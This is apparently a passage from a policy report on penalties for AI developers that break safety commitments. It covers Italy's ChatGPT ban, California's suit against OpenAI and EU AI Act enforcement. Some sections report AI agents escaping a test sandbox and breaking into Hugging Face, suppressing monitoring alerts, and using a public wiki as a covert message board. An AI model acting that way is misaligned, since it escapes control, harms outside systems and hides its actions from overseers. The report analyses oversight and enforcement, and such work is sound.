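A regulator with the power to revoke licences can threaten to exclude a developer, but a large developer may doubt that the regulator would do it, just as large drug companies can doubt that they would be excluded. A threat to revoke the licence for a single model is more believable, because customers can often switch to the developer's previous model. But losing one model's licence costs the developer less, so the regulator might need to add a fine.

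Both House proposals already contain revocable licences, but for the verification organizations rather than developers. The government must revoke a licence if, for example, the organization loses its independence from the AI industry or models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. This threat is easier to carry out than one against a leading developer, as long as another licensed organization can take over the work.

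It could also make auditors too ready to find fault. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization can keep its licence after a developer's safeguards fail if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. None of the listed grounds for revocation specifically covers false alarms. Suppose auditors responded by flagging 60 percent of breaches instead of 50, and 15 percent of compliant developers instead of 5. The gap between the two rates would still be 45 percentage points, so the same fines would deter the same breaches, but compliant developers would pay them three times as often.

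## Enforcement against AI developers so far

No regulator appears to have fined or suspended an AI developer for breaking a published safety commitment. The closest cases concern personal data, runaway AI agents and a dispute over military contracts. They show how quickly a penalty can take effect and whether courts uphold it, but they are very weak evidence about whether penalties deter developers.

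One reason is that there are few large developers. Suppose there are five, and each has a 40 percent chance of committing a serious breach in any year, for an average of two breaches a year. If a new penalty had no effect, there would still be a 34 percent chance of one breach or none in the following year, so even a halving in the number of breaches could easily be luck.

### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

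On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT see the titles of other people's conversations. PPC Land reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case to 30 March.

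The Garante told OpenAI what it would have to change to get the ban lifted. OpenAI expanded its privacy notice, gave people in Europe a form to opt out of having their data used in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks.

The Italian ban resembles a suspension that lasts until a developer passes a new audit. The Garante imposed it before finishing its investigation, and OpenAI could end it by complying. OpenAI evidently expected to lose more by staying out of Italy, or by provoking similar bans elsewhere in Europe, than by making the changes. But the changes were mostly notices and forms, and a developer that had to delay a major release might hold out for longer.

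The ban made OpenAI fix a problem, but there is no sign that an earlier penalty against another developer had deterred it. In February 2023 the Garante had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because it did not check users' ages. ChatGPT still had no age check when the Garante banned it. OpenAI may not have noticed the Replika case, or may have thought it irrelevant.

In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million after concluding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a note by the law firm WSGR.

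In March 2025, a Rome court suspended the decision to fine OpenAI, and a year later it annulled the decision, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The court ruled that Italy had no authority to judge the case, PPC Land reports. It did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. In the EU, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the data breach, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the fine.

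Appeals make enforcement more accurate if courts cancel only undeserved fines, but a court that rules on which country has authority will cancel deserved ones too. If a developer expects courts to cancel half of all fines on grounds like this, the threat of a fine deters only half as much.

The ban, by contrast, had changed OpenAI's conduct almost three years before the court annulled the fine. Acting this quickly risks lasting harm to an innocent developer, because customers who leave during a ban may not come back.

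### A disputed promise

A dispute from February 2026 comes closer to this report's question, though no penalty is known to have followed. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model itself.

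The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards its own safety framework required, which would also have violated California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides' arguments.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such independence and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording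 ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The main disagreement is about what OpenAI's promise meant, so better access to the company's records would not settle it. The law could interpret unclear promises against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. Developers would then have a reason to make their promises clear before a release, though some might promise less.

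The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident and its safety practices more generally.

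The suit rests on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", as the California Attorney General's Office put it. The second law covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta uses it to argue that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

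The first argument comes close to treating a broken safety commitment as an offence. But it concerns internal policies rather than published commitments, and customers cannot rely on policies they have never seen. Bonta's case is stronger where OpenAI also described its precautions in public.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, and KQED reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. No routine audit revealed the escape, and an audit timed to a product's release could easily have missed the problem, because it arose during internal testing. But victims report only the breaches they notice. If the agents had escaped without attacking anyone, there might have been nobody outside OpenAI to report it.

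The state then learned more by investigating. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, so outsiders knew of about a third at most. This share isn't an estimate of how many breaches an audit would catch, because a developer can lose control of an agent without breaking a promise.

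Even a state that can subpoena documents depends heavily on the developer's cooperation. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### What California is asking for

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance. Such an order doesn't punish past conduct, but a court can punish a company that disobeys it.

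The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Here too, the total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue for the $50 billion developer in the previous section. If it counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion.

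California courts have counted large numbers of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty covered about 240,000 violations of this law and a related one, at $1,250 each. A developer deciding whether to break a commitment can't predict how a court will count violations, so it may give little weight to the larger figure.

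Finally, Bonta wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and surrender its profits from the violations. Surrendering profits cannot by itself deter a breach unless the developer is certain to be caught. In the running example, the developer would lose $12 million, but deterrence requires a loss of $28.1 million because the audit misses half of all breaches. The court would also have to estimate how much OpenAI earned by testing its models with too few precautions, because no invoice will show that amount.

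The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 would allow much larger penalties per violation, but it fits the July incident poorly. As KQED explains, developers must report an incident to the state only if it injures or kills someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice that violates another law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

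### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

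OpenAI made its most costly known change before California sued. In August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The threat of penalties may have contributed. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) shows that fifteen states had demanded answers on 3 August. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its own systems had been compromised, either of which could also explain the slowdown.

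Pusateri's complaint about being singled out raises a real difficulty, because developers have a reason to publish less if candour leads to lawsuits. At the time of KQED's report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed such escapes. Others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. Bonta supported his case partly with OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported problems.

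At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over a different matter, the harm they say ChatGPT does to children and vulnerable adults. The Florida Attorney General also tries to hold Altman personally liable in its complaint. Personal liability could affect managers who would lose little from a penalty on their company.

### A request to stop everyone

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups asked the same San Francisco court for a much more drastic remedy. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

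The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they base their argument more on the danger of the technology than on broken promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

A halt could protect the public, and a developer would have less reason to fear falling behind if its main rivals had to stop too. But a halt would not encourage developers to keep their commitments, because it would apply equally to those that had kept them and those that hadn't. Developers would have that incentive only if the court let each one resume after meeting clear conditions, as the Garante did with OpenAI.

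### Questions and threats from the European Commission

The European Commission first used its new powers under the AI Act on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after they took effect, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

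More than 30 companies received requests. Most had not already been in informal contact with the AI Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such requests let the AI Office find out with little effort who has prepared for the law, and they don't imply that a company has broken it.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

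By then OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late.

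In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). By early December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations, possibly before the end of the month (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). It had not announced a fine or a recall in either case.

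The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers disagree about its scope, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Hugging Face attack happened a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and one of the models involved had not been released.

A recall would also be an awkward response to that attack, because withdrawing a product from European customers wouldn't stop a developer in California from testing an unreleased model. The loss of European sales might still deter careless testing, if the Commission had the legal power to order a recall over it. To protect the public directly, a regulator would need some control over the tests.

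### The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to exclude Anthropic, a leading developer, from part of its market, but not because of a safety breach. After Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and tried to stop all military suppliers from doing business with it (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

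Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked it. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related declaration while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). A company can win in court too late to undo the damage, as Arthur Andersen did.

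On 28 August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing the government's critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. The separate case in Washington was still pending at the time. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, has said the designation remains in force at the department and for its suppliers despite a judge's ruling.

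The Pentagon may have been willing to try to exclude Anthropic partly because it had an alternative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the move against Anthropic. This fits the pattern in other industries, where exclusion is most credible against firms that customers can replace. The Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic suggests that OpenAI was not a perfect replacement.

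The dispute also shows how officials can misuse a power to exclude. Anthropic risked losing military business because it kept limits on how its models could be used. If officials can punish a developer for keeping such limits, other developers have less reason to set them. A law that allowed exclusion only after an independent auditor had found a specific breach would make such misuse harder, because a court could check whether the auditor had made the finding and whether the evidence supported it.
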